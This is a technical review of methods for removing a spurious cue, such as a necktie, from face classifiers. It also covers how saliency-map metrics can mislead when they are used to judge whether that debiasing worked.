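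Equalized-odds gaps come from counting yes-or-no decisions, so they have no useful gradient. The critic provides a smooth substitute. It reads the activations just before the last layer for a whole batch of photographs and returns one number, an estimate of the bias in that batch. Savani and colleagues alternate between training the critic to match the measured bias and training the classifier on

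$$\max\{1,\; \lambda(|\hat\mu| - \epsilon + \delta) + 1\}\cdot L_{\text{task}},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the critic's estimate, $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable bias, $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ sets the strictness. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 10$, an estimated bias of 0.14 doubles the task loss. The classifier can lower the product by making fewer errors or by lowering the estimated bias.

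Once the estimate falls below $\epsilon - \delta$, the multiplier is 1 and the procedure is ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the change in the map may then come from extra training alone, so the comparison needs the control model described earlier.

The algorithm finally chooses a new threshold, which can change the fairness figures but not the map, by the proof above. An experimenter who wants to link the fall in the gap to the change in the map should therefore choose the vanilla model's threshold by the same rule.

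Savani and colleagues' simplest baseline, random perturbation, shows why a changed saliency map can be misleading. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times, and keeps the most accurate version whose bias is acceptable. Almost every pixel's saliency will change a little, but only the selection step is related to ties.

### Removing the attribute from internal features

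An adversary can also read the network's internal features. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* gives a reason to do this. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves that if the adversary also receives the true label, its best achievable objective value $L^*$ limits the unfairness of every classifier built on those features:

$$|FPR_1 - FPR_0| + |TPR_1 - TPR_0| \;\le\; L^*.$$

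In the proof, the adversary can use a classifier's answers as its guesses about group membership. If those answers differ between groups, the guesses are better than chance. So if even the best adversary does no better than chance, no classifier on these features can have an equalized-odds gap. Zhang and colleagues' adversary gives no such guarantee for other classifiers, because it receives only one classifier's output.

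Unlearning with a confusion loss also works on internal features. In Stanley and colleagues' version, the feature-extracting part of the network and a final layer for the task train together first. Next, the features stay fixed while a new final layer learns to predict the bias group. The features then train again, so as to keep the task accurate while pushing the group predictions towards chance. A common form of the confusion loss is

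$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k,$$

where $q_k$ is the predicted probability of group $k$ out of $K$. It is lowest when every group gets the same probability. Stanley and colleagues stopped once the task accuracy no longer rose and the group accuracy no longer fell, which took only five passes through the data.

Training the features so that a group predictor fails should reduce saliency wherever the network detects the attribute. If the attribute is "wearing necktie", this is mostly the area around the tie. If the attribute is gender, it may include the hair, the jaw and the mouth, where detecting smiles requires some of the same features. Even if the group predictor performs at chance, a new one might still detect the attribute in the features.

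Even perfect independence would not guarantee low saliency. In the toy example, the feature $u - r$ has the same distribution for both values of $r$, so an adversary that sees only this feature cannot guess $r$. Yet the feature's derivative with respect to $r$ is $-1$. This is possible because independence depends on the feature's distribution across people, while saliency depends on how the network computes the feature from one person's picture.

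### Separate models for each group

Stanley and colleagues also trained one network on everybody for five passes, then trained a separate copy further on each group. Among people who all wear ties, a tie cannot help distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces, so one might expect both copies to stop using it.

There are two reasons for doubt. First, the shared training may already have given the tie some weight. The tie's contribution is about the same for everyone in the tie group, so further training on that group can leave the weight unchanged and adjust a constant elsewhere. Second, the copies learn different base rates. In the example above, 80% of people with ties are smiling, compared with 20% of people without. When a face is ambiguous, the copy trained on the tie group will tend to predict "smiling" and the other copy will tend to predict "not smiling".

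The choice of which copy to use depends on the tie, so the system as a whole could rely heavily on ties even if neither copy's map showed any saliency on the tie. Because there is no single debiased map to compare with the vanilla model's, an experimenter has to compare each group separately.

### Penalising gradients inside a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add the region to the training loss. Their method requires a mask $M$ that is 1 on pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

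$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \Big( M_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat y_{nk} \Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where $n$ runs over photographs, $d$ over pixels and $k$ over classes, $\hat y_{nk}$ is a predicted probability and $\theta_i$ is a weight. The middle term grows when small changes to the masked pixels would change the output. Ross and colleagues usually set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000, which made this term about as large as the task loss.

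They chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients in relevant places should be. They kept the penalty soft because even masks drawn by people may be imprecise. When nobody can say which pixels are irrelevant, they suggest training a network, masking the pixels with the largest gradients, and training again. Repeating this produces a series of networks that use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them.

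*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses the gradient of the task loss in the penalty instead. This changes how much each photograph contributes to the penalty. For a two-class network, let $p$ be the predicted probability of a smile and $y$ the true label (1 for a smile). Both penalties equal the squared gradient of the logit (the score before $\sigma$ is applied) multiplied by a factor.

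| Gradient in the penalty | Factor | Undecided ($p=0.5$) | Correct and confident ($p=0.99$, $y=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log probabilities | $(1-2p)^2$ | 0 | 0.96 |
| Task loss | $(p-y)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

With the task-loss version, the penalty is close to zero on photographs that the network classifies correctly and confidently. In a biased dataset, these tend to be the photographs where the tie predicts the correct label.

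Pahde and colleagues then used another version for stability. It divides the gradient inside the mask by the overall size of the gradient:

$$L_{\text{RRR}} = \frac{|\nabla_x f_p(x)| \cdot M}{\|\nabla_x f_p(x)\|_2\, \|M\|_2},$$

where $f_p$ is the logit of the predicted class. A network can lower this ratio by reducing its sensitivity to the tie or by increasing its sensitivity to everything else. Any measure that divides saliency inside the region by total saliency has the same ambiguity. They also tried contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), which splits the network's forward computation into a contribution $\beta(x_M)$ from the masked pixels and a contribution $\beta(x - x_M)$ from the rest, and penalises

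$$\frac{e^{\beta(x_M)}}{e^{\beta(x_M)} + e^{\beta(x-x_M)}}.$$

All of these penalties should lower saliency inside the mask more directly than a fairness objective would. Whether they lower reliance to the same degree is less certain. A gradient describes a tiny change to a pixel, while removing a tie is a large change. If $x_0$ is a face without a tie and $x_1$ the same face with one, the effect of the tie on the score is

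$$f(x_1) - f(x_0) = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{ds} f\big(x_0 + s(x_1 - x_0)\big)\, ds.$$

The penalty flattens the score near real photographs, which lie at the two ends of this path. The score can still rise steeply in the middle, where the picture shows a half-transparent tie that no training photograph contains.

The penalty's main side effect is that it suppresses valid features inside the mask along with the tie. This matters little for a patch below the chin, but much more for a gender mask that includes the mouth. When a bias covered the whole picture, such as a change in brightness, Dreyer and colleagues had to mask everything, and the penalty mostly pushed their networks towards arbitrary features. The penalty also slows training, by about 73% for one network.

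### Working on a concept direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that replaces the mask with a direction $h$ in the network's activations. The correlation-based direction that worked best for Dreyer and colleagues is

$$h = \sum_{x,t} (a(x) - \bar a)(t - \bar t),$$

where $a(x)$ is the vector of activations at a chosen layer, $t$ is 1 if the photograph shows a tie and 0 if not, and bars denote averages. The methods assume that this single direction captures the tie and little else.

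Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) and projective ClArC (P-ClArC) both move the activations along $h$:

$$a'(x) = a(x) + \gamma(x)\,h.$$

If $h$ has length 1, then $\gamma(x) = z - h \cdot a(x)$. This choice sets the component along $h$ to the same value $z$ for every photograph. A-ClArC takes $z$ from photographs with ties and applies the change while fine-tuning the later layers. P-ClArC takes $z$ from photographs without ties and applies the change whenever the classifier is used, without retraining.

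P-ClArC makes the component along $h$ constant, so the output's gradient along $h$ is exactly zero, and saliency that reached the tie pixels through this direction disappears. This happens only if the map is computed with the projection in place. A map computed from the original weights without the projection would be identical to the vanilla map.

The projection removes more of the tie signal when $h$ is better aligned with the true direction. If their cosine similarity is 0.6, the projection leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}$, or 80%, of the true direction's length. At 0.9, it still leaves 44%. Directions as poorly aligned as the regression-based ones described earlier would leave most of the tie signal.

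A-ClArC's effect is less certain. During fine-tuning everyone appears to wear a tie, so the later layers have to use other evidence, but nothing forces them to stop responding to the tie. If the only later layer is linear, with weights $w$ and a constant $b$, the tie direction adds the same amount, $(w \cdot h)z$, to every score. A change in $b$ can offset this, so the loss does not determine $w \cdot h$. After fine-tuning, the component along $h$ varies again and still affects the score unless $w \cdot h$ is zero. This fits Pahde and colleagues' results on medical images, where A-ClArC made outputs less sensitive to artifacts but barely lowered the relevance on them. They likewise suggest that the method encourages alternative strategies without directly penalising use of the artifact.

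Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced, adds that penalty. If $\tilde f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the extra loss is

$$L_{\text{RR}} = \big(\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when a small step along the tie direction leaves the output unchanged. For a network with several outputs, the method first combines them with weights $m$. Random weights of $+1$ and $-1$ worked better than all ones, perhaps because with all ones, a tie that raised one output and lowered another equally would incur no penalty.

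RR-ClArC has to freeze every layer up to the chosen one, because $h$ would lose its meaning if the activations changed. The network therefore still detects ties, and training can change only how the later layers use that information. The penalty should lower saliency on the tie more reliably than A-ClArC does, but it has the same weakness as input gradients. Even if the slope is flat at the training photographs, the output can still differ greatly between a photograph with a tie and one without.

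### Damage to valid features

In practice, a direction often mixes the unwanted feature with useful ones. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, call the resulting harm "collateral damage". Their example is skin cancer detection, where a network may represent the colour patterns of a lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. In a smiling classifier, the tie direction might also represent suits, formal portraits and the facial expressions people have in them.

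P-ClArC is most at risk of this because it removes the whole direction from every image. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' three CelebA networks, it cut accuracy on the ordinary test set from 93.7% to 56.6%, though it made almost no difference in the other two. A-ClArC and P-ClArC also affect every class at once. When Dreyer and colleagues used them to remove a timestamp that a network had learned to use as evidence for a kind of fish, accuracy fell for classes such as "digital clock", for which digits are relevant evidence. RR-ClArC can avoid this by penalising only the output for the fish, but too strong a penalty lowered overall accuracy.

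Reactive P-ClArC projects only when a photograph meets some condition, for instance when its activations indicate the artifact. With $c(x)$ equal to 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the update becomes

$$a'(x) = a(x) + c(x)\,\gamma(x)\,h.$$

This protects valid features in photographs without ties, but it can still damage them in photographs with ties. It also makes the network switch between computations depending on whether it detects a tie. A gradient map doesn't capture this kind of on-off switch, so it may show no saliency on the tie.

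### Supplying the bias during training

Two methods from 2025 begin by giving the network the biased feature. *BAdd*, by Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, starts by explaining why a network trained in the ordinary way keeps relying on the bias. Most training photographs fit the bias, so the network soon classifies them well by using it. The few exceptions then have large losses and push the weights away from the bias. But this step makes the network worse on the many photographs that fit, and their combined gradient pushes the weights back.

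BAdd breaks the cycle by adding a vector $b(x)$ that encodes the protected attribute to the features $g(x)$ that enter the last layer:

$$\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W(g(x) + b(x)) + \rho\big).$$

The vector $b(x)$ can come from a separate classifier for the attribute or from the labels. Because $b(x)$ already accounts for the photographs that fit the bias, their losses stay low and $g$ learns mostly from the exceptions. Sarridis and colleagues then drop $b(x)$ and refit only the last layer on $g(x)$.

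BAdd does nearly the reverse of A-ClArC, which makes the tie signal the same for everyone so that it carries no information. BAdd supplies the correct signal by another route, so the rest of the network doesn't have to extract it from the pixels. Saliency on the tie should fall because the features then contain little information about it, and in the two bird photographs that Sarridis and colleagues show, the map does move from the background to the bird. The method requires some exceptions in the training data. The refit is also a weak point, because if $g(x)$ still contains traces of the tie and the refitting data are biased, the last layer may learn to use them.

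Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, extend this idea to several biases at once and follow it with gradient-suppression fine-tuning. One encoder per attribute produces a vector $b_j$. During the first stage, the network adds these vectors to its own features $g$, giving more weight to those that point in a similar direction to $g$. In the second stage it uses $g$ alone, and each bias vector loses the part that lies along $g$:

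$$l_j = b_j - \frac{g \cdot b_j}{\|g\|^2}\, g.$$

The loss then gains the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_j \big(\nabla_g L_{\text{task}} \cdot l_j\big)^2, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

Unlike RR-ClArC, which uses one fixed direction for all photographs and freezes the layers below it, this method uses a direction that varies by photograph and keeps training the layers that produce $g$. Removing the part along $g$ is meant to protect useful information, but it also exempts any bias that lies along $g$.

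Dwivedi and colleagues overstate the penalty's effect when they say it enforces "provable invariance" to the known biases. The penalty is small and soft. Because it uses the gradient of the task loss, it has the same $(p-y)^2$ factor as before and nearly vanishes on confident, correct answers. They themselves suggest that gender remains partly entangled with make-up in their CelebA network. Saliency on a known cue should fall after this procedure, but the penalty alone gives little assurance that it will on the photographs where the cue works best.

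### When the training objective is also the test

If a method trains a network to have small gradients inside a mask, finding small gradients there shows that the optimisation worked, but is poor evidence that the network relies less on the tie. Testing on new photographs shows whether the small gradients generalise, but it still measures the same quantity the network was trained to reduce.

The same problem arises with activations. Dreyer and colleagues evaluated RR-ClArC partly with the TCAV score (testing with concept activation vectors), which is the share of biased images for which

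$$\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h > 0.$$

They expect about 0.5 from a network that is insensitive to the bias. But RR-ClArC squares and minimises exactly the quantity on the left, so the score gives RR-ClArC an advantage over methods that don't optimise that quantity. The region can be circular too, because Dreyer and colleagues' collar masks came from the same kind of concept direction that the ClArC methods use. If that direction missed part of the collar, the mask could miss it too.

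Evaluating with a different kind of map reduces the problem. In the necktie study, RR-ClArC penalises gradients at an internal layer, while the evaluation adds up relevance inside a rectangle of pixels. The loss does not guarantee that this relevance will fall, although both quantities depend on the same later layers. Accuracy on altered images is a more independent measure. Pahde and colleagues inserted artifacts into test images and checked whether the networks still gave the right answers, which requires no gradient or saliency map.

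When a method trains on a fairness objective, a change in the saliency map is more informative than a smaller fairness gap. Savani and colleagues' method, for example, can optimise the equalized-odds gap directly, so training should shrink it. For RR-ClArC, which has no fairness term, the gap is more informative than the map. Sztukiewicz and colleagues' design is strong because it measures both outcomes for both kinds of method.

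## Measuring how much saliency falls in the region

Measuring the saliency in a region requires an algorithm that produces a saliency map and a formula that combines the map's values in that region into one number. Either can make saliency appear to fall when the classifier relies on the region as much as before, or hide a real drop in reliance.

### How four methods compute a map

SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM all start from a trained network, a picture $x$ and a score $f(x)$, such as the logit for "smiling". The plain gradient map gives pixel $i$ the value $\partial f/\partial x_i$. These maps tend to be speckled. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by averaging the maps of several noisy copies of the picture:

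$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

A survey, *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), gives the usual $\sigma$ as 10% to 20% of the pixel value range. $M$ can be any gradient-based map. When comparing two models, it makes sense to use the same noisy copies for both, so that the random draws don't add to the difference. *SmoothGrad* reports that adding noise during training also makes the maps cleaner, so a debiasing method that trains on noisy pictures could change the map for reasons unrelated to ties.

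The gradient can be zero even for an input that affects the output, and averaging doesn't fix this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 and would be 0 if the input were 0. If the smiling score had similarly levelled off by the time a tie was fully visible, the tie would get no saliency.

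Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline picture $x'$ to the actual picture:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + s(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, ds.$$

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the average gradient along the line is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer, 1. In general, the values add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. The method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per picture.

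A black image, the baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest for image networks, is a poor choice for neckties. The formula for a pixel's saliency has the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for a black pixel, so a black tie would have no saliency however much the network depended on it. A better baseline is the same photograph with the tie painted out. Only the tie pixels then differ from the baseline, so by completeness their saliency values add up to exactly the effect of the tie on the score.

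LRP starts with the score itself and distributes it backwards through the network. If neuron $j$ contributes $z_{jk}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, the basic rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k,$$

where $R$ is relevance. A neuron with relevance 10 whose inputs contributed 8, 5 and −3 passes back 8, 5 and −3. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Software usually modifies this rule for stability. The default in detoxai, the Python package of the DetoxAI toolkit, is a set of rules called EpsilonPlus, which distributes relevance only along positive contributions in the convolutional layers.

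Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs on every image, because the rule depends on how a network computes its output. Fine-tuning could therefore, in principle, change an LRP map without changing the function from pixels to score. Gradients and Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on that function.

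Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer, each of which is a coarse grid showing where the network detected some feature. It averages the gradient of the score over each grid of $Z$ cells and uses the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

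### Resolution, sign and class

| Method | Finest detail | Negative evidence | Hazard for a necktie region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Pixel | Kept unless the software takes absolute values | Misses a tie whose effect has levelled off |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | Kept | Misses black ties with a black baseline |
| LRP | Pixel | Kept | Can change without a change in the function |
| Grad-CAM | Cell of the chosen layer | Set to zero | Mixes the tie with the chin; misses a tie that counts against the class |

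Grad-CAM maps had 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, and ResNet-50 gives 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel picture. Each ResNet-50 cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a necktie rectangle may span only a few cells. In a standard object-localization test, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest patch above 15% of the map's maximum. The class or the box was wrong for 56.5% of pictures, and the class was wrong for 30.4%, so the box was wrong in roughly 38% of the correctly classified pictures. Plain gradients did worse, with the class or the box wrong for 61.1% of pictures.

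The final ReLU in Grad-CAM removes all evidence against the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted to locate objects. But if a classifier treats a tie as evidence against smiling, a Grad-CAM map for "smiling" may be blank on the tie both before and after debiasing.

Serianni and colleagues had a related problem with networks that have a single yes-or-no output, for which a standard Grad-CAM map shows evidence only for "yes". They used the gradient of the output's absolute value, $|f(x)|$, so the map shows evidence for whichever answer the network gave. This works for a single model but complicates comparing two. When debiasing corrects a mistake on a photograph, the network's answer flips, so the debiased model's map shows evidence for the opposite answer from the vanilla model's map. These are often the photographs on which the tie mattered most. Fixing the class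 in advance, for example to the true label, avoids the switch.

When a network has separate scores for "smiling" and "not smiling", its decision depends on the difference between them. Suppose a tie adds 2 to the "not smiling" score and nothing to the "smiling" score. A map of the "smiling" score would be blank on the tie, although the tie affects every decision. The detoxai source code computes one map per class, using only that class's score. Computing the map from the difference between the scores would include effects on both.

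### Tests with a planted bias

In *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps against a bias whose location they knew. Each picture showed a handwritten digit on a background with different textures in its upper and lower halves. In each biased training set, one digit always appeared with a particular texture, which could be in either half. The networks had to label every pixel with the digit it belonged to. They did learn the bias, since they segmented the biased digit less well when the textures were random. Hoyer and colleagues then measured what fraction of the background's saliency fell in the half with the biased digit's texture, which would be about 0.5 for an uninformative map.

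Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all scored about 0.5. A method of their own scored above 0.9. It removes parts of the picture and looks for the smallest part that preserves the network's answer. In its basic form for one score, it finds the mask $M$ that minimises

$$\lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 + \max\big(f(x) - f(p(x, M)),\, 0\big),$$

where $p(x, M)$ keeps the picture where $M$ is 1 and replaces the rest, for instance with a constant colour. The first term favours a small mask, and the second adds a penalty if the score drops. For this test the digit always stayed visible, so the mask selected only background. The masks had just 4 by 4 cells, but Hoyer and colleagues averaged the gradient maps down to the same resolution, so the gap between the methods can't be put down to detail.

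Integrated Gradients did better at detecting that some bias was present. However, it gave the background a lot of saliency for both biased and unbiased digits, so it would raise false alarms. The tested version also leaves out the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the result is weaker evidence about the standard method. The test also used a texture that fills half the picture, which is a different target from a smaller region such as a tie.

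The Waterbirds experiment by Serianni and colleagues gives some support to Grad-CAM. As they strengthened the planted link between bird and background, Grad-CAM's overlap with the bird fell by 42% and worst-group accuracy fell by 74%, from 0.81 to 0.21. The two measures moved in the same direction but not by the same proportion, contrary to their statement that the proportional falls matched almost exactly. Neither experiment tested LRP, the method behind the main charts of the necktie study.

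### The region metrics

Let $p_{ij}$ be the saliency of pixel $(i,j)$, $R$ the region, $|R|$ its number of pixels and $P$ the whole picture. The superscripts $V$ and $D$ stand for the vanilla and debiased models. Sztukiewicz and colleagues define five metrics.

The Rectangle Relevance Fraction (RRF) is the region's share of the whole map, and the High-Relevance Fraction (HRF) is the share of the region's pixels above a threshold $\epsilon$:

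$$\text{RRF} = \frac{\sum_{R} p_{ij}}{\sum_{P} p_{ij}}, \qquad \text{HRF} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{R} \mathbb{1}\{p_{ij} > \epsilon\}.$$

An experimenter computes both for each model separately and hopes that they fall. The Average Difference in Region (ADR) and the Decreased Intensity Fraction (DIF) compare the two maps pixel by pixel, and higher is better:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{R} \big(p^V_{ij} - p^D_{ij}\big), \qquad \text{DIF} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{R} \mathbb{1}\{p^D_{ij} < p^V_{ij}\}.$$

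The fifth metric, Rectangle Difference Distribution Testing (RDDT), computes the difference $d$ between the two models' average saliency in the region for each photograph, then runs a one-sided t-test on these differences. It returns 1 if $p < 0.01$ and 0 otherwise. Since $d$ is the photograph's ADR, RDDT only tests whether the average ADR is above zero, and it has any fault that ADR has.

RDDT also depends heavily on the number of photographs. Suppose $d$ averages 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 400 photographs, $t = 0.001 / (0.02/\sqrt{400}) = 1$, so RDDT is 0. With 2,500 photographs and the same average fall, $t = 2.5$, which exceeds the cut-off of about 2.33, so RDDT is 1.

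### A worked example

Take a region of four pixels.

| | Vanilla | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Region pixels | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 3, 4.5, 1, 1.5 |
| Region total | 15 | 10 |
| Map total | 60 | 50 |
| RRF | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The pixel differences are 3, −0.5, 2 and 0.5, so ADR is $5/4 = 1.25$. Saliency fell in three of the four pixels, so DIF is 0.75. HRF depends on the threshold. With $\epsilon = 2.5$ it falls from 0.75 to 0.50, but with $\epsilon = 4.2$ it is 0.25 for both models. The workshop version of the necktie study leaves HRF out.

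The region lost a third of its saliency, but its share of the map fell by only a fifth, because the rest of the map shrank too. If the share had stayed at 0.25, the region's saliency would still have fallen from 15 to 12.5, and ADR would have been 0.625. So half of the ADR in this example comes from the whole map getting weaker.

The share can fall because other evidence gained weight, which is also a weakness of the ratio penalty described earlier. If saliency in the region had stayed at 15 while saliency in the rest of the map rose from 45 to 60, RRF would also have fallen from 0.25 to 0.20, and ADR would have been zero.

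### Attention-IoU

Serianni and colleagues' metric, Attention-IoU, compares two maps. It adapts intersection over union, a standard measure of how well two outlines overlap, to maps with continuous values. It first divides each map by the sum of its absolute values, then computes

$$B(M_1, M_2) = \frac{\sum_{ij} (\hat M_1)_{ij}(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} \Big(\frac{(\hat M_1)_{ij} + (\hat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\Big)^2},$$

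where the hats mark the divided maps. The mask score is the average of $B$ between a saliency map and the outline of a feature. The heatmap score is the average of $B$ between the maps for two attributes, such as "smiling" and "male". Serianni and colleagues prove that $B$ doesn't change when one multiplies either map by a positive constant, or when one enlarges both maps by the same factor.

To calculate a mask score for the worked example, we have to make an assumption about the rest of the map. Suppose 15 pixels outside the region share the remaining saliency equally, with 3 each in the vanilla map and about 2.67 each in the debiased map. The mask score then falls from 0.58 to 0.49.

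But the mask score also depends on how concentrated the saliency outside the region is. If one pixel held all 45 units of saliency outside the region in the vanilla map, the region's share would still be 0.25, but the mask score would be 0.26 instead of 0.58. So a debiased network that focused sharply on the mouth could get a much lower mask score for the tie even if the tie's share of the saliency stayed the same. RRF doesn't depend on this concentration, so it is easier to interpret as an amount of saliency in a known region. The heatmap score is useful when nobody can draw the region.

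### Scale

Halving the weights and constant of a classifier's last layer changes no decision made at a threshold of zero, because no score changes sign. But it halves the score's gradient everywhere, along with its Integrated Gradients map and, apart from small stabilising terms, its LRP map. The values in the example region become 3, 2, 1.5 and 1, and the map's total becomes 30.

| | Before | After halving |
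|---|---|---|
| RRF | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ADR | | 1.875 |
| DIF | | 1 |

DIF is at its maximum, and ADR is higher than in the original example, even though the classifier makes the same decisions. If the whole map halved on every photograph, RDDT would most likely be 1 too. Debiasing methods can easily change the overall size of the scores, for instance through extra training or a penalty on gradients.

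The scale of a saliency map computed from the probability also depends on the network's confidence. The gradient of a probability $q$ is the gradient of the logit multiplied by $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% confident. A network that became more confident would therefore have a weaker map everywhere, even if it weighted the evidence in the same proportions. The logit is safer, provided the comparison also includes the share of saliency that falls in the region.

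### Sign

Suppose the tie counts strongly against the class, so that the vanilla model's saliency values in the region are −6, −4, −3 and −2, and debiasing changes each of them to −1. The average goes from −3.75 to −1, so ADR is −2.75. Every value went up, so DIF is 0. By both metrics the method failed, although the tie's influence on the score shrank by almost three-quarters. With absolute values, ADR is +2.75 and DIF is 1.

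This case is likely to come up whenever the map explains the true label. If a tie is evidence of not smiling, its relevance is positive for unsmiling people and negative for smiling people. Sztukiewicz and colleagues saw this pattern in their vanilla maps. Suppose the tie's average relevance goes from +4 to +1 for unsmiling people and from −4 to −1 for smiling people. ADR is then +3 in the first group and −3 in the second. On a balanced test set these cancel, so the overall ADR is zero even though the tie's influence fell by three-quarters in both groups.

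Signed maps can also make RRF meaningless. If the region totals 5 and the rest of the map contains +10 and −14, the whole map totals 1 and the region's share is 500%. With absolute values, the share is $5/29$, or 17% (assuming no cancellation within the region). Some earlier metrics avoid this problem by counting only positive relevance, but they ignore associations that count against the class.

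An experimenter needs both the signed and the absolute average, because absolute values alone can't show a reversal like the one in Zhang and colleagues' coin-flip example.

The saliency of a pixel depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after adding the colour channels. If a pixel has relevance +3 for red, −2 for green and −1 for blue, adding the channels first gives 0, and taking absolute values first gives 6. Hoyer and colleagues take absolute values before adding, while detoxai adds the signed channels. A network that responded to a tie's colour rather than its brightness could therefore have noticeably less saliency on the tie in detoxai's maps.

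### Noise

If debiasing only shuffled saliency at random, each pixel's saliency would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and DIF would be near 0.5. A DIF of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that debiasing succeeded in half the region.

The noise level can also be lower than 0.5, because DIF counts only strict decreases and so never counts a pixel that is zero in both maps. If Grad-CAM sets 40% of the region's pixels to zero in both maps, and the rest change at random, DIF is about 0.3. Enlarging a coarse map also makes neighbouring pixels rise and fall together. When a rectangle lies mostly within one or two Grad-CAM cells, DIF will therefore often be close to 0 or 1 for a single photograph, however many pixels the rectangle contains.

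The best way to find the noise level is to calculate DIF between two vanilla models that differ only in their random seed. If those two give a DIF of 0.48 and the debiased model gives 0.52, the debiased model's result is close to what a change of seed alone produces.

### How the published maps were scaled

The code in detoxai doesn't take absolute values, but it does rescale. It adds up the colour channels, finds the largest absolute relevance $m$ in the map, and replaces each value $r$ with

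$$r' = \frac{r + m}{2m}.$$

The code rescales relevance separately for each picture and class, so that zero becomes 0.5, the strongest possible positive value becomes 1 and the strongest possible negative value becomes 0. This looks like a display convention, because the *Getting started* guide for Zennit, the software the code is built on, also uses the absolute maximum to centre a heatmap on zero before saving it as an image.

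Sztukiewicz and colleagues took the maps for both their figures and their metrics from DetoxAI. The package's LRP function returns only rescaled maps, and a caption in one version of the study indicates that 0.5 represents zero relevance. The published metrics therefore probably come from rescaled maps.

This has a large effect on RRF. Every pixel with no relevance now counts as 0.5, so a blank region still gets a share close to its share of the picture's area. Suppose the rectangle covers 5% of the picture and contains 25% of the relevance, and the average relevance over the whole map is 1% of the maximum. On the rescaled map,

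$$\text{RRF} = \frac{0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.01}{1 + 0.01} = 0.052.$$

If debiasing moved all the region's relevance elsewhere, RRF would fall only to $0.05/1.01$, or 0.0495. This is a drop of a quarter of a percentage point, even though the region's true share of relevance would have fallen from 25% to zero.

For ADR, the rescaling removes the scale problem, because halving a map also halves $m$, but it makes every pixel's value depend on the strongest pixel. Suppose a pixel on the tie has relevance 3 in both models, but the strongest pixel, on the mouth, drops from 12 to 6. The tie pixel's rescaled value rises from 0.625 to 0.75. If this happened to every pixel in the region, ADR would be −0.125 and DIF would be 0, although the relevance in the region had not changed.

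The sign problem remains, since the rescaling keeps negative relevance below positive relevance. The rescaling also explains why the published ADR values are so small. In the workshop version by Sztukiewicz and colleagues, the chart's axis runs from about −0.005 to 0.010. On rescaled maps, an ADR of 0.010 means that the region's average relevance fell by 2% of the map's maximum. That could be a substantial change, because a typical pixel's relevance may be only a few percent of the maximum, but the rescaled number alone doesn't show whether it is.

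HRF is affected too, because a threshold below 0.5 would count every pixel with no relevance as highly relevant. Anyone repeating the study should compute the metrics on the raw relevance and rescale only for display.

### What to report

A comparison needs both the region's share of the map's saliency and the absolute change in the region's saliency, because each covers a case that the other misses. The share should use absolute values so that positive and negative relevance can't cancel. For the change, it is worth giving each model's signed average and average magnitude, in logit units where the method allows it. The region's area should be given with the share, because a region that covers 5% of the picture has a 5% share on a completely uniform map.

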